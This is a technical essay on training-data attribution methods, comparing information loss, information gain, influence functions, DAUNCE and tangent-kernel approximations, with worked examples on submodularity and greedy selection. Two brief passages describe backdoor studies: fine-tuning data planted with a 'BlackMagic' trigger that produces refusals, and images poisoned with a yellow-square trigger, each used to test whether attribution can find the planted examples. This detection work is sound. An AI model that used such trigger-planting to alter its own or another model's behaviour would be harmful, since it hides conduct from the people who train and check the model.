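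Ignoring the size of the residual can make explanations much easier to understand. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to guess a surname's language of origin and asked which training names had helped it classify "Vasyukov" as Russian. The influence function returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", while RelatIF returned names that, like "Vasyukov", end in "kov".

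Selecting examples by information loss instead of influence may only modestly reduce their effect on the query. In the RelatIF removal test on handwritten digits, deleting the most helpful example according to the influence function raised the query's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with about 0.0085 for RelatIF. The standard errors were 0.002 to 0.003, so the difference could be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence about information loss, which doesn't penalize leverage as RelatIF does. An unusual photograph can still score higher under information loss, though an odd label doesn't raise its score.

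The lack of a sign in information loss is harder to defend. When the model gets a query right, a training example is harmful if removing it would strengthen the correct prediction. Someone looking for data that supports a prediction doesn't want such examples on the list, and someone looking for label errors wants them listed separately. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist with a messy dataset may want to see the examples from both influence functions and RelatIF. Information loss could not replace either method for finding mislabeled images.

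In practice, labels still affect the results in other ways. The features come from a network trained on the labels. In their removal tests, Tailor and colleagues also use the gradient of the score for the query's correct class, and consider only training images with that class label. This restriction excludes, for example, a horse in the same pose as the query deer, whose covariance with the deer could be large and either positive or negative. So those tests can't show how well the method would separate helpful classes from harmful ones by itself.

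### Older diagnostics that include the labels

In case deletion, statisticians compare models with and without particular observations. The standard reference is *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982). *A Predictive View of the Detection and Characterization of Influential Observations* (Johnson and Geisser, 1983) presents a Bayesian version, which is the early method closest to information loss. It compares the predictive distributions for new outcomes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

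For the two Gaussian distributions of the query's output, with S and without it, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\ln\frac{v_*^{\setminus S}}{v_*}}_{\text{information loss}} + \;\tfrac12\left(\frac{v_*+\Delta^2}{v_*^{\setminus S}}-1\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the actual change in the prediction. The labels enter through $\Delta$. If we average over the labels that S might have had, as predicted from the remaining data, $\Delta^2$ averages to $v_*^{\setminus S}-v_*$ and the second term disappears. Information loss is therefore the expected value of the older kind of diagnostic before anyone looks at the removed labels.

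In the line example with a noise variance of 20, the divergence is 0.06 nats for (1, 5), 0.04 for each copy of (1, 14) and 0.39 for (3, 29). The outlier (1, 5) now scores higher than the other points at x = 1. The score of (3, 29) falls below its information loss of 0.69 because its label is only 4 away from the 33 that the model predicts without it, and that prediction has a standard deviation of about 9.

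Bayesian statisticians still use such diagnostics, usually to find observations that affect the parameters as a whole. *Bayesian inference for scale mixtures of skew-normal linear models* (2024) describes the Kullback–Leibler version as the most popular and flags an observation when the divergence exceeds 0.22 nats, which is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time. By that rule, only (3, 29) is influential in the line example. *A Bayesian Proportional Mean Model Using Panel Binary Data* (2025) lists several other divergences for the same purpose.

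The divergence doesn't measure the direction of the change either, so it wouldn't separate helpful examples from harmful ones. But it would distinguish a surprising label from an expected one, and in the Gaussian model it takes little more computation than information loss.

### DAUNCE: using uncertainty to estimate influence

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty but still keeps the labels and the sign. It starts from a trained model and makes many slightly different versions of it. For each version, it draws a random subset of the training data, adds a random disturbance to each example's part of the training objective, and continues training. The attribution score is the covariance, across all the versions, between the loss on a training example and the loss on the query.

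They show that this covariance approximates the influence function, up to a constant factor. In linear regression with a squared loss, a small change in an output changes the loss by that amount times the residual. The covariance of the losses is therefore roughly

$$r_i\,r_*\,c_i$$

where $r_*$ is the residual on the query. Information loss uses the same $c_i$, squares it and leaves both residuals out. For DAUNCE, uncertainty is only a way of calculating the score without inverting a curvature matrix, and what it estimates is still a change in loss. Like the covariance score of Kreer and colleagues, it is additive over groups.

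Pan and colleagues found that using correlation instead of covariance, a change they compare to RelatIF, worked slightly better. On CIFAR-10, it raised the linear datamodeling score from 0.124 to 0.130 for the main version of their method and from 0.081 to 0.109 for a version modelled on TRAK, but made no difference for another version. Their scores improved as they trained more versions of the model, and a fitted curve levelled off at about 0.16. The scores were about as good as those from EK-FAC influence functions and better than those from TRAK.

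The main practical advantage of DAUNCE is that a simplified form needs no access to a model's parameters or gradients. Pan and colleagues used it on GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 exam questions, 500 of which contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a refusal as the answer. For new questions with that word, the highest-ranked training examples they show consistently include the planted ones. They show only a few randomly chosen queries and don't report how many of the 500 planted examples the method recovered.

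## Tangent features: giving a trained network an uncertainty

A trained network gives the same photograph the same score for "deer" every time. The variance of its output is therefore zero, whether or not the subset S was in the training data, and the entropy formula takes the logarithm of zero. Tailor and colleagues get a variance from how much the output would change if the network's parameters were slightly different.

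### A distribution over outputs

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a single output of the network, such as its raw score for "deer". For parameters $\theta$ close to the trained ones,

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + \phi_x^\top(\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad \phi_x = \nabla_\theta f_{\hat\theta}(x)$$

The entries of the gradient $\phi_x$ are the tangent features of $x$. There is one for each parameter, and it tells us how fast the output changes as that parameter changes. If the parameters vary independently around their trained values with variance 1, the outputs at two inputs have covariance

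$$k(x,x') = \phi_x^\top\phi_{x'}$$

This function is the empirical neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under it if small changes to the parameters move their outputs together, even if the inputs look nothing alike. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) gives an example from a network that predicts the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. The kernel places CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂, although the two compounds share no chemical elements. Their electrons behave in a similar and unusual way, which was not included in the training labels.

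The usual justification for this kernel is the linearised Laplace approximation. A Laplace approximation represents uncertainty about the parameters as a Gaussian centred on their trained values, with covariance equal to the inverse curvature of the training objective. The linearised version also replaces the network with the linear formula above, which makes the output Gaussian. With a squared loss, Gauss-Newton curvature and a prior variance of 1, the inverse covariance of the parameters equals the matrix $\Lambda$ from the certainty model.

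This justification is weaker for the model without S, because the certainty model keeps the original features instead of recomputing them as gradients at the parameters that training without S would produce.

### The kernel before and after training

The neural tangent kernel comes from a 2018 theory of very wide networks. As the layers get wider, the kernel at the random initial parameters approaches a fixed function, and training changes it less and less. In the limit, training on a squared loss is equivalent to regression with that fixed kernel, so the network can't learn which inputs to treat as similar.

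Networks of ordinary size can. Take a made-up network with two input numbers and four parameters, $f(x) = a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$. Its kernel is

$$k(x,x') = (a_1^2+b_1^2)\,x_1x_1' + (a_2^2+b_2^2)\,x_2x_2'$$

If all the parameters start at 1, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a covariance of 0, so they count as unrelated. If the label is always nine times the first number in the input, training moves $a_1$ and $b_1$ to 3 and the other two parameters towards 0. The covariance is then 18, which is also the variance at each input, so the two inputs are exact copies under the kernel. Two examples can therefore count as redundant or not depending on whether we take the gradients before or after training.

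Tailor and colleagues use the gradients after training because those gradients reflect what the network has learned. For the superconductor network, regression with the trained kernel was off by 2.24 kelvin on average, compared with 2.11 kelvin for the network itself. Regression with the initial kernel was off by 21.7 kelvin, which is more than the average temperature of 17.5 kelvin.

In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) also found that the theoretical equivalence doesn't hold well in practice. When they added a layer to a network and updated the kernel to match, the network's and the kernel's prediction errors didn't change in the same way. This is evidence against the kernel from the theory of wide networks, but it is little evidence about the kernel at the trained parameters.

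### One output, treated as a regression target

A ten-class network has ten outputs and so ten gradients per image. To keep the calculation manageable, Tailor and colleagues use only one output, which in their removal and backdoor tests is the raw score for the query's correct class. But the probability of "deer" depends on how much its score differs from the other classes' scores. A training image that mainly moves the "deer" and "horse" scores together can therefore seem important even if it hardly affects the probability.

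The next simplification is to treat classification as regression. A linearised Laplace approximation for a two-class classifier would instead use

$$\Lambda = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the classes. An image with $p_i = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, about 25 times the weight of an image with $p_i = 0.99$. Regression gives both a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, so it ignores the extra information that an example near the boundary between classes provides. There is also a tangent-kernel theory for classification losses, which *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) develops. There the trained outputs have to satisfy an equation containing the gradient of the loss, which for the usual classification loss has no simple solution like that of regression.

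### Random projection

Storing two million gradient entries for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 400 gigabytes. Like TRAK, the method of Tailor and colleagues therefore shortens each gradient with a random matrix $A$, here with entries of +1 and −1:

$$\phi_x = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\,A\,\nabla_\theta f_{\hat\theta}(x)$$

The experiments use $K = 4{,}096$ for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. For RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they use the language model BERT and $K = 20{,}480$. At four bytes per number, the projected CIFAR-10 features take only 0.8 gigabytes.

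Projection adds random errors to the inner products. After projection, two unrelated gradients typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt K$ in magnitude, which is 0.016 for the image datasets and 0.007 for RTE. The standard justification for projecting is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees small errors in distances and inner products. But information loss and influence functions also invert a matrix, which can magnify small errors.

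Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, work out how large $K$ has to be. Without regularisation, it must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is often close to the number of training examples. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, so 20,480 is enough, but 4,096 may be far too small for CIFAR-10. With regularisation, which influence functions call damping, the required size depends on the effective dimension instead. In the certainty model this is

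$$d = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j+\sigma^2}$$

where the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for the training data. A direction with an eigenvalue much larger than $\sigma^2$ counts as about one, and a direction with a much smaller eigenvalue hardly counts. The effective dimension also equals the sum of the leverages of all the training examples.

In experiments with 5,000 training examples, a projection size of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to nearly reach the best linear datamodeling score. By that rule, 4,096 numbers are enough for an effective dimension of up to about 400 if the required multiple is 10, or about 40 if it is 100. The theory covers influence scores, but information loss uses the same kind of product, so similar limits should apply.

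Projection causes another error if part of the query's gradient is perpendicular to all the training gradients. That part has no effect on the exact influence scores, but projection can give it a nonzero inner product with the training gradients. Hu and colleagues call this leakage and show that it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

### Layer scaling and noise

For the image networks in the removal and backdoor tests, Tailor and colleagues also rescale the gradients to match the NTK parameterisation, which writes each weight in a layer with $n$ inputs as a new parameter divided by $\sqrt n$, up to a constant. The network's predictions stay the same, but the gradient with respect to the new parameter is smaller by the same factor, so the layer's contribution to the kernel is divided by $n$. This is equivalent to giving the original weights a prior variance of $1/n$ instead of 1.

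This is a reasonable prior, but Tailor and colleagues don't use it for BERT or in the CIFAR-10 coreset test, so the kernels in those experiments weight the layers differently. For BERT, they also use only the gradients of the linear layers. This leaves out the word embeddings, so the embeddings are fixed in the certainty model.

Multiplying the kernel and the observation noise $\sigma^2$ by the same number leaves information loss unchanged, so only their ratio matters. The kernel has no natural scale, as rescaling the layers shows. In the superconductor network, its largest eigenvalues ranged from a million to a billion. This makes it hard to choose $\sigma^2$ from what is known about errors in the labels.

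A very small $\sigma^2$ can also cause numerical problems. *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) points out that full regression with the trained kernel uses directions with very small singular values. A larger $\sigma^2$ suppresses these directions.

To tune $\sigma^2$ for the removal tests, Tailor and colleagues use 25 queries and three repeats for each value in their grid, and measure how much removal changes the model's margin. If the grid goes from $10^{-6}$ to $10^6$ in steps of ten, tuning takes 975 retraining runs for each method and dataset, even when the method scores subsets without retraining.

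Influence functions are also sensitive to regularisation. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising regularisation from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score of one version of influence functions. With TRAK, a projection to 8,192 numbers did badly when regularisation was low, but larger projections did better than smaller ones once regularisation was tuned. This explains why larger projections sometimes gave worse results in the original TRAK experiments, which had left the question open.

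This matters for comparisons with TRAK, whose default regularisation is zero. Tailor and colleagues describe tuning $\sigma^2$ for their own methods, but no similar tuning for TRAK. If they used the default on RTE, TRAK had to invert a matrix with 20,480 rows and a rank of at most about 2,500, which has no ordinary inverse. The lack of regularisation could then explain part of TRAK's disadvantage on RTE.

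Hu and colleagues found that strong regularisation made the projected scores closer to the unprojected ones, but an intermediate value usually predicted retraining best, so tuning for accurate projection can't replace tuning against retraining. Heavy regularisation makes the score easier to approximate partly by ignoring low-curvature directions, which were useful for predicting retraining in the ASTRA experiments. Wang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the regularisation of influence functions without retraining, and in their tests it often came close to the best value.

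### Cost, and what TRAK shares

Computing the features takes one pass over the training data, which Tailor and colleagues compare to the compute needed for one epoch. The projection also takes compute. *GraSS* (2025) puts an ordinary matrix projection at $K$ times the number of parameters, or about eight billion operations per image for the ResNet-9. The chosen output depends on the query's class, so handling queries from every class would take ten sets of features for all of CIFAR-10.

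Storing one set takes $N \times K$ numbers. Information loss also requires building and inverting $\Lambda$ for the full data, but queries of the same class can share the result. Each greedy removal then takes a rank-one update of about $K^2$ operations, or 17 million for the image datasets. Scanning all 50,000 candidates takes about $N \times K$ operations, or 205 million, so the search can take more computation than the update.

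Tailor and colleagues give TRAK the same random projection and the same $K$ as their own methods, and run it on a single trained model instead of several. But TRAK takes gradients of the log-odds of the correct class, which also depend on the other classes. So in the removal and backdoor tests, the two methods differ in their features as well as their scores. Only the coreset test uses the same output for both, so it gives the cleanest comparison of the scores.

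### How closely the linear model follows the network

Regression with the trained kernel had nearly the same average error as the superconductor network, but two models with similar average errors can still disagree about individual inputs. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this agreement more directly in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. For each of eight combinations of network and dataset, they fitted a kernel model to the training data and compared the probabilities that it and the network gave to the correct class. The Kendall rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, and the accuracies differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

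Engel and colleagues also varied the kernel. The table shows the correlations for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT on a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The projections have 10,240 numbers.

| Kernel | ResNet-18 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs, normalised | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| All outputs, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.5 |
| All outputs, normalised and projected | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| Sum of outputs, normalised and projected | 0.407 | 0.72 |

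Projection made the kernel model only slightly less faithful, and for the ResNet-18 it cut the computation from 389 hours to just over one. Reducing all the outputs to their sum hurt faithfulness far more on that network. Tailor and colleagues instead use the score for one relevant class, which may work better, but they don't normalise the gradients to equal length, and skipping that step also made the kernel model less faithful in this comparison.

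A less faithful model may still be good enough for attribution. Engel and colleagues also trained a network on images in which a yellow square signaled a false label. On test images with the square, the unnormalised kernel model had a correlation of 0.125 with the network. But they could still use the same kernel to detect poisoned images, by flagging a test image if three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. This method caught 99.97% of the poisoned images with almost no false alarms.

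The linear approximation may work better for language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a linear model describes regularised fine-tuning well. If so, removing examples and fine-tuning again would change the features little. This argument less clearly applies to the BERT model that Tailor and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs with ordinary weight decay.

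Even with a good linear approximation, retraining would be hard to predict. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists singular curvature, unconverged training and chance differences between retraining runs among the obstacles to influence functions. The prior in the certainty model removes the first, because it ensures that $\Lambda$ always has an inverse, but the other two remain.

The comparisons with trained networks also test the kernel model's predictions, whereas information loss uses only its variance. Kaplan and colleagues found that the variance before conditioning on any training data rose at the boundaries between well-separated groups of materials, but they found no such pattern where the groups were hard to tell apart. Tailor and colleagues check how closely their faster scores match information loss, but only within the certainty model. A more direct test would train many networks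 with and without a subset and compare how much their outputs vary. This test would still be imperfect, because differences between training runs aren't the same as uncertainty about what the data imply.

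## Scoring a subset by the certainty it provides on its own

Information gain is the fall in uncertainty about a query's output when the certainty model learns from a subset S alone. Tailor and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(S; x_*) = \mathcal{H}[f_*] - \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid S] = \tfrac12\ln\frac{k_{**}}{v_*^{S}}$$

Here $k_{**}$ is the variance of the query's output before the model has learned anything, and $v_*^{S}$ is the variance after it has learned from $S$:

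$$v_*^{S} = k_{**} - k_{S*}^\top\,(K_S+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k_{S*}$$

The list $k_{S*}$ contains the kernel values (prior covariances) between the query and the examples in $S$, and $K_S$ contains those among the examples in $S$. The score doesn't depend on training examples outside $S$, so a photograph keeps the same score even if the training set contains fifty copies of it.

Choosing data to reduce uncertainty about particular predictions is an old idea in active learning, the study of which examples to collect or label next. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1992 paper by David MacKay.

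Tailor and colleagues give two reasons for replacing information loss with information gain. Calculating information loss requires conditioning on nearly the whole dataset, and greedy selection has no approximation guarantee for it. The first reason matters less when the gradients are projected, because the matrix $\Lambda$ then has 4,096 rows however many examples contribute to it. Building it from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 840 billion multiplications, but both scores also require projecting the gradients, which takes several hundred times as many. The second reason depends on information gain being submodular, which in general it isn't.

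### Agreement at high noise

The replacement would do no harm if both scores picked the same subsets. Tailor and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives a condition under which they do. For a fixed subset size, as the observation noise $\sigma^2$ grows, both scores approach

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}k(x_i,x_*)^2}{2\,k_{**}\,\sigma^2}$$

with errors that shrink in proportion to $1/\sigma^4$.

The proof approximates the inverse $(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ by $I/\sigma^2$, which is accurate when $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix $K$. For information gain, $v_*^{S}$ is then approximately $k_{**}$ minus the sum of squared kernel values divided by $\sigma^2$. The result follows because $\ln(1-u)$ is close to $-u$ for small $u$.

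For information loss, removing $S$ raises the variance by $\alpha_S^\top Q_S\,\alpha_S$, where $\alpha_S$ lists the weights of the removed labels in the prediction and $Q_S$ is their covariance given the remaining data. Under the approximation, each weight is $k(x_i,x_*)/\sigma^2$ and $Q_S$ is $\sigma^2 I$, so the rise is the same sum, $\sum_{i\in S} k(x_i,x_*)^2$, divided by $\sigma^2$. The score divides this rise by the variance after training on all the data, which is still close to $k_{**}$ at high noise.

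The two scores agree when the whole training set has barely reduced the model's uncertainty, which is a demanding condition. Suppose, for example, that the training set consists of ten copies of the query, the prior variance is 1, and we score a single copy.

| Noise σ² | Information gain (nats) | Information loss (nats) | Variance left after all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.199 | 0.052 | 0.01 |
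| 10 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.000500 | 0.000495 | 0.99 |

At a noise of 0.1, the copy's information gain is 23 times its information loss. The two agree to within 1% at a noise of 1,000, but at that level all ten copies together remove only 1% of the variance. As the noise increases, both scores approach the same sum over individual examples, so near that limit neither score accounts for diversity.

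The expansion in the proof converges only if $\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which depends on the network. That eigenvalue is 10 in the example with ten copies. In the superconductor network of Kaplan and colleagues, the largest eigenvalues were far above the largest value in Tailor and colleagues' tuning grid.

By the same lemma, both criteria have the same best subset at sufficiently high noise, provided that one subset has a larger sum of squared kernel values than any other. The proof requires a noise level inversely proportional to the gap between the best and second-best sums. With thousands of candidates, the two best subsets will usually differ by one image near the cutoff, so the gap may be tiny. This matters less because swapping two nearly equal images hardly changes the score.

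### Adding one example at a time

Finding the best subset again requires a search, and Tailor and colleagues again use greedy selection, this time by adding examples. Let $A$ be the set chosen so far, and let $\Lambda_A$ be the matrix $\Lambda$ built from $A$ alone. Adding a candidate $x$ adds $\phi_x\phi_x^\top/\sigma^2$ to this matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after such a change, gives the new variance at the query:

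$$v_*^{A\cup\{x\}} = v_*^{A} - \frac{(c_x^A)^2}{\sigma^2+v_x^A}, \qquad c_x^A = \phi_x^\top\Lambda_A^{-1}\phi_*, \qquad v_x^A = \phi_x^\top\Lambda_A^{-1}\phi_x$$

The next example is the candidate with the largest fraction. The numerator is the squared covariance between the candidate's output and the query's, given what the model has already learned from $A$, and the denominator is the variance of the candidate's label. If two candidates have the same covariance with the query, the one whose label varies more is less informative, because more of that variation is unrelated to the query.

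The rule for information loss has $\sigma^2 - v_i$ in the denominator instead, so for a given covariance, a higher variance lowers a candidate's rank under information gain but raises it under information loss.

Once the procedure chooses an example $m$, an exact copy of $m$ keeps a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+v_m)$ of its covariance with the query, where $v_m$ is the variance of $m$'s output just before the choice. Near-copies lose almost as much covariance, so they drop in the ranking.

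### Turning each step into a vector search

This rule still has to evaluate every remaining candidate at every step. A vector database could avoid that, because its index finds the stored vectors that have the largest inner products with a given vector without scanning the whole collection. The numerator suits such a search because $c_x^A$ is the inner product of $\phi_x$ with $r_A = \Lambda_A^{-1}\phi_*$, but the denominator doesn't, because $v_x^A$ depends on the candidate in a more complicated way and changes after every choice.

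Tailor and colleagues get rid of the denominator with the same kind of step that produces an influence function. They give the candidate a weight $\varepsilon$, differentiate the query's variance at $\varepsilon = 0$, and assume that the variance keeps falling at that rate until $\varepsilon = 1$. The result is

$$v_*^{A\cup\{x\}} \approx v_*^{A} - \frac{(c_x^A)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

so the next example is the one with the largest $(\phi_x^\top r_A)^2$. At the start, $r_A$ is just the query's feature vector. After that it is a residual query, the query's features minus the part that the chosen examples explain, so the search moves on to directions that they don't cover. Unlike an influence function, the method repeats the first-order step after every choice, which is how interactions between examples come back in.

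The rule squares the inner product, so a strongly negative value counts as much as a strongly positive one. Some indexes can search by absolute value. With others, one can search twice, with $r_A$ and $-r_A$, and merge the results. The time to update the residual query doesn't depend on how many candidates the database holds. Tailor and colleagues designed the rule for such a database but did not build one.

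Dropping the denominator overstates each reduction in variance by a factor of $1 + v_x^A/\sigma^2$. The error is therefore largest for candidates with high variance, which tend to have long gradients. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 and the query's features are (1, 0). An example with features (1, 0) would lower the variance by 0.91, and one with features (2, 2) would lower it by 0.49. The approximation puts these reductions at 10 and 40, so it picks the worse example. The impossible size of these numbers doesn't matter in itself, because the method uses them only for ranking and then updates $r_A$ exactly. When $\sigma^2$ is 100, the exact rule also prefers (2, 2), so the approximation picks the right example.

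The same shortcut would work for information loss, so fast retrieval is not a reason to prefer information gain. Weighting a removed example and differentiating with respect to that weight leads to a search with $\Lambda^{-1}\phi_*$, where $\Lambda$ is computed from the remaining data. The error would usually be smaller than for information gain, because the approximate rise in variance is $1-h_i$ times the exact rise, and the leverages $h_i$ are small on average for CIFAR-10. The corresponding ratio for information gain, $v_x^A/\sigma^2$, has no upper limit.

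Tailor and colleagues tested both approximations on two classes of CIFAR-10, using a three-layer network. They measured relative information, the share of the nats obtained by greedy information loss that an approximation recovers. As the noise rose, information gain approached information loss at every subset size they tried, and it recovered nearly 100% once $\sigma^2$ reached 10,000. At a noise of 1,000, the residual-query version stayed close to exact information gain across subset sizes.

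This agrees with Lemma 1 and shows roughly where high noise begins for this small network, but the value could be much higher or lower for a network with a different kernel scale. The benchmark is also greedy, so 100% means doing as well as greedy information loss, which may not find the best subset. Based on this check, Tailor and colleagues recommend the residual-query version as the default. They suggest exact information gain for moderate numbers of candidates, and information loss when staying close to the removal experiment matters most.

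### The submodularity claim

Tailor and colleagues say that information gain is submodular and that greedy selection is therefore guaranteed to reach at least about 63% of the best possible score. Information gain never falls as the set grows, but information about a single query can have increasing returns, in which case it is not submodular.

In this example, each weight has a prior variance of 1, the noise is 0.1, the query has features (1, 0), and the two training examples have features (1, 1) and (0, 1).

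| Examples learned | Variance at the query | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| both | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The example (0, 1) adds nothing by itself but adds 0.59 nats after (1, 1). Similarly, weighing one parcel helps you find the weight of another only if you also know their combined weight. The larger gain after (1, 1) violates submodularity, which requires that an example never add more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it.

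Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an even simpler case. When two fair coins are tossed, seeing one gives no information about whether they landed differently, but seeing both settles it. They also prove that information gain is submodular if the observations are independent given the target. In the certainty model, the labels are independent given all the weights, but not given the query's output alone. In the parcel example, the other two measurements are still related once the first parcel's weight is known, because both depend on the second parcel.

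Information about all the weights is therefore submodular, as Bach (2013) also shows for experimental design in *Learning with Submodular Functions*. In the example above, (0, 1) provides 1.20 nats of information about the two weights when it comes first and 0.92 when it comes second. Hübotter and colleagues also prove submodularity for Gaussian processes when the targets include every selectable example. Tailor and colleagues note that they measure information about the query instead of the parameters, which are the usual choice in this field. Submodularity is no longer guaranteed with that change.

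Using entropy creates a separate problem, even when the examples are unrelated. Suppose the query's features are (1, 1), the two examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the noise is still 0.1. Each example removes 0.91 of the query's variance of 2, regardless of order. But the first one adds 0.30 nats and the second adds 0.90, because the same reduction is a larger share of a smaller variance. Greedy selection chooses the same examples whether it maximises nats or variance reduction, so it makes more sense to look for a guarantee about the variance.

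That guarantee can also fail badly. Suppose the noise is still 0.1, the query is still (1, 0), and the two examples must come from (1, 10), (0, 10) and two copies of (0.1, 0). The first two are the best pair and reduce the variance by 0.83. Neither reduces it much alone, so greedy selection takes the two copies instead and reduces the variance by only 0.17, a fifth of what was possible. In nats, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.90. More extreme numbers can bring the share arbitrarily close to zero. The residual-query rule does find the best pair here, because it ignores the high variance that gives (1, 10) a low score under the exact rule.

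### The guarantee that remains

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, studied the same selection problem in ordinary regression, choosing a few variables that together best predict another. In the certainty model, the candidate variables are the noisy training labels, and the variable to predict is the query's output. The exact greedy rule then matches forward regression, a standard procedure that at each step adds the variable that most improves the fit.

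The label of (0, 1) is what statisticians call a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling an irrelevant part of another variable. The reduction in variance is submodular if there are no suppressor effects, but Bach calls this condition "rather strong".

Das and Kempe therefore measure how far a score is from being submodular. If $F(S)$ is the reduction in variance from learning $S$, the submodularity ratio is

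$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,T}\;\frac{\sum_{i\in T}\big[F(L\cup\{i\})-F(L)\big]}{F(L\cup T)-F(L)}$$

where $L$ is any part of the greedy set, including none of it, and $T$ is any group of other examples no larger than the greedy set. The ratio compares what the members of $T$ would add separately with what they add together. Greedy selection achieves at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible reduction in variance, which is the familiar 63% when $\gamma = 1$.

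For the pair (1, 1) and (0, 1), the separate reductions are 0.48 and 0, and the joint reduction is 0.84. This makes $\gamma$ about 0.57 and the guarantee about 43%. In the example where greedy selection chose the two copies, $\gamma$ is about 0.01, so the guarantee is about 1%.

Higher noise improves matters. Das and Kempe prove that $\gamma$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' correlation matrix. In the certainty model, label noise keeps this eigenvalue at or above

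$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest prior variance of any training example's output. If the noise equals $\kappa$, greedy selection is sure to achieve at least 39% of the best reduction, and if it is nine times $\kappa$, at least 59%. This is a much weaker requirement than the one in Lemma 1, which compares the noise with the largest eigenvalue of the whole kernel matrix. With 5,000 similar deer photographs, that eigenvalue could be thousands of times $\kappa$. There can therefore be a useful range of noise levels where greedy selection has a decent guarantee and interactions between examples still matter.

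However, a strong guarantee about variance reduction can be a weak one about information gain. If the best subset removes 99.9% of the variance and the greedy one removes 63%, their information gains are 3.45 and 0.50 nats. The two measures agree only when the reductions are small.

The residual-query rule has an even weaker guarantee. If all feature vectors have the same length, it matches orthogonal matching pursuit, for which Das and Kempe prove a bound of $1-e^{-\gamma\lambda}$. Here $\lambda$ is a smallest eigenvalue of the same kind and is at most 1. Tailor and colleagues don't normalise their gradients, so this bound doesn't directly apply.

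Greedy selection may do much better in practice than in these worst cases. In Das and Kempe's experiments on two real datasets and a synthetic one, the correlation matrices were close to singular, which makes the eigenvalue bound nearly useless, but the submodularity ratios were considerably larger. They suggest this partly explains why greedy methods often work well on highly correlated data.

The closest evidence for attribution comes from *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024), which chooses fine-tuning data for a language model by how much it reduces uncertainty about one prompt. The paper assumes that the variance reduction is submodular and acknowledges that this can fail. It reports that the assumption held in its data, where each further example reduced the uncertainty by less than the one before. However, its features were text embeddings of equal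 length, and tangent features may behave differently. The check also covered only the sequence of examples that the greedy method chose, and shrinking gains along that sequence can't rule out a much better subset. In the example where greedy selection achieved a fifth of the best reduction, its gains also shrank, from 0.091 for the first copy to 0.076 for the second.

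## One small dataset scored by every criterion

Information gain and information loss can choose different pairs even with only three training examples. In this example, the certainty model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and an observation noise of 0.25. The query's features are (1, 0.5), so its output is the first weight plus half of the second. Training examples $a_1$ and $a_2$ are exact copies with features (1, 0), so each label is a noisy measurement of the first weight. The third example, $b$, has features (0, 1), so its label is a noisy measurement of the second weight.

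After $n$ measurements, a weight has variance $0.25/(0.25+n)$, which is 1 with no measurements, 0.20 with one and 0.11 with two. The variance at the query is the variance of the first weight plus a quarter of the variance of the second.

| Set S | Variance after learning only S | Information gain (nats) | Variance after removing S | Information loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
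| $b$ | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| $a_1, a_2$ | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| $a_1, b$ | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| all three | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.02 |

Information gain is higher for $a_1$ and $b$ than for the two copies, $a_1$ and $a_2$, because $b$ adds more information than a second measurement of the first weight. Information loss is higher for the two copies, because removing them leaves no measurement of the weight that matters most. If we remove $a_1$ and $b$ instead, $a_2$ still measures that weight.

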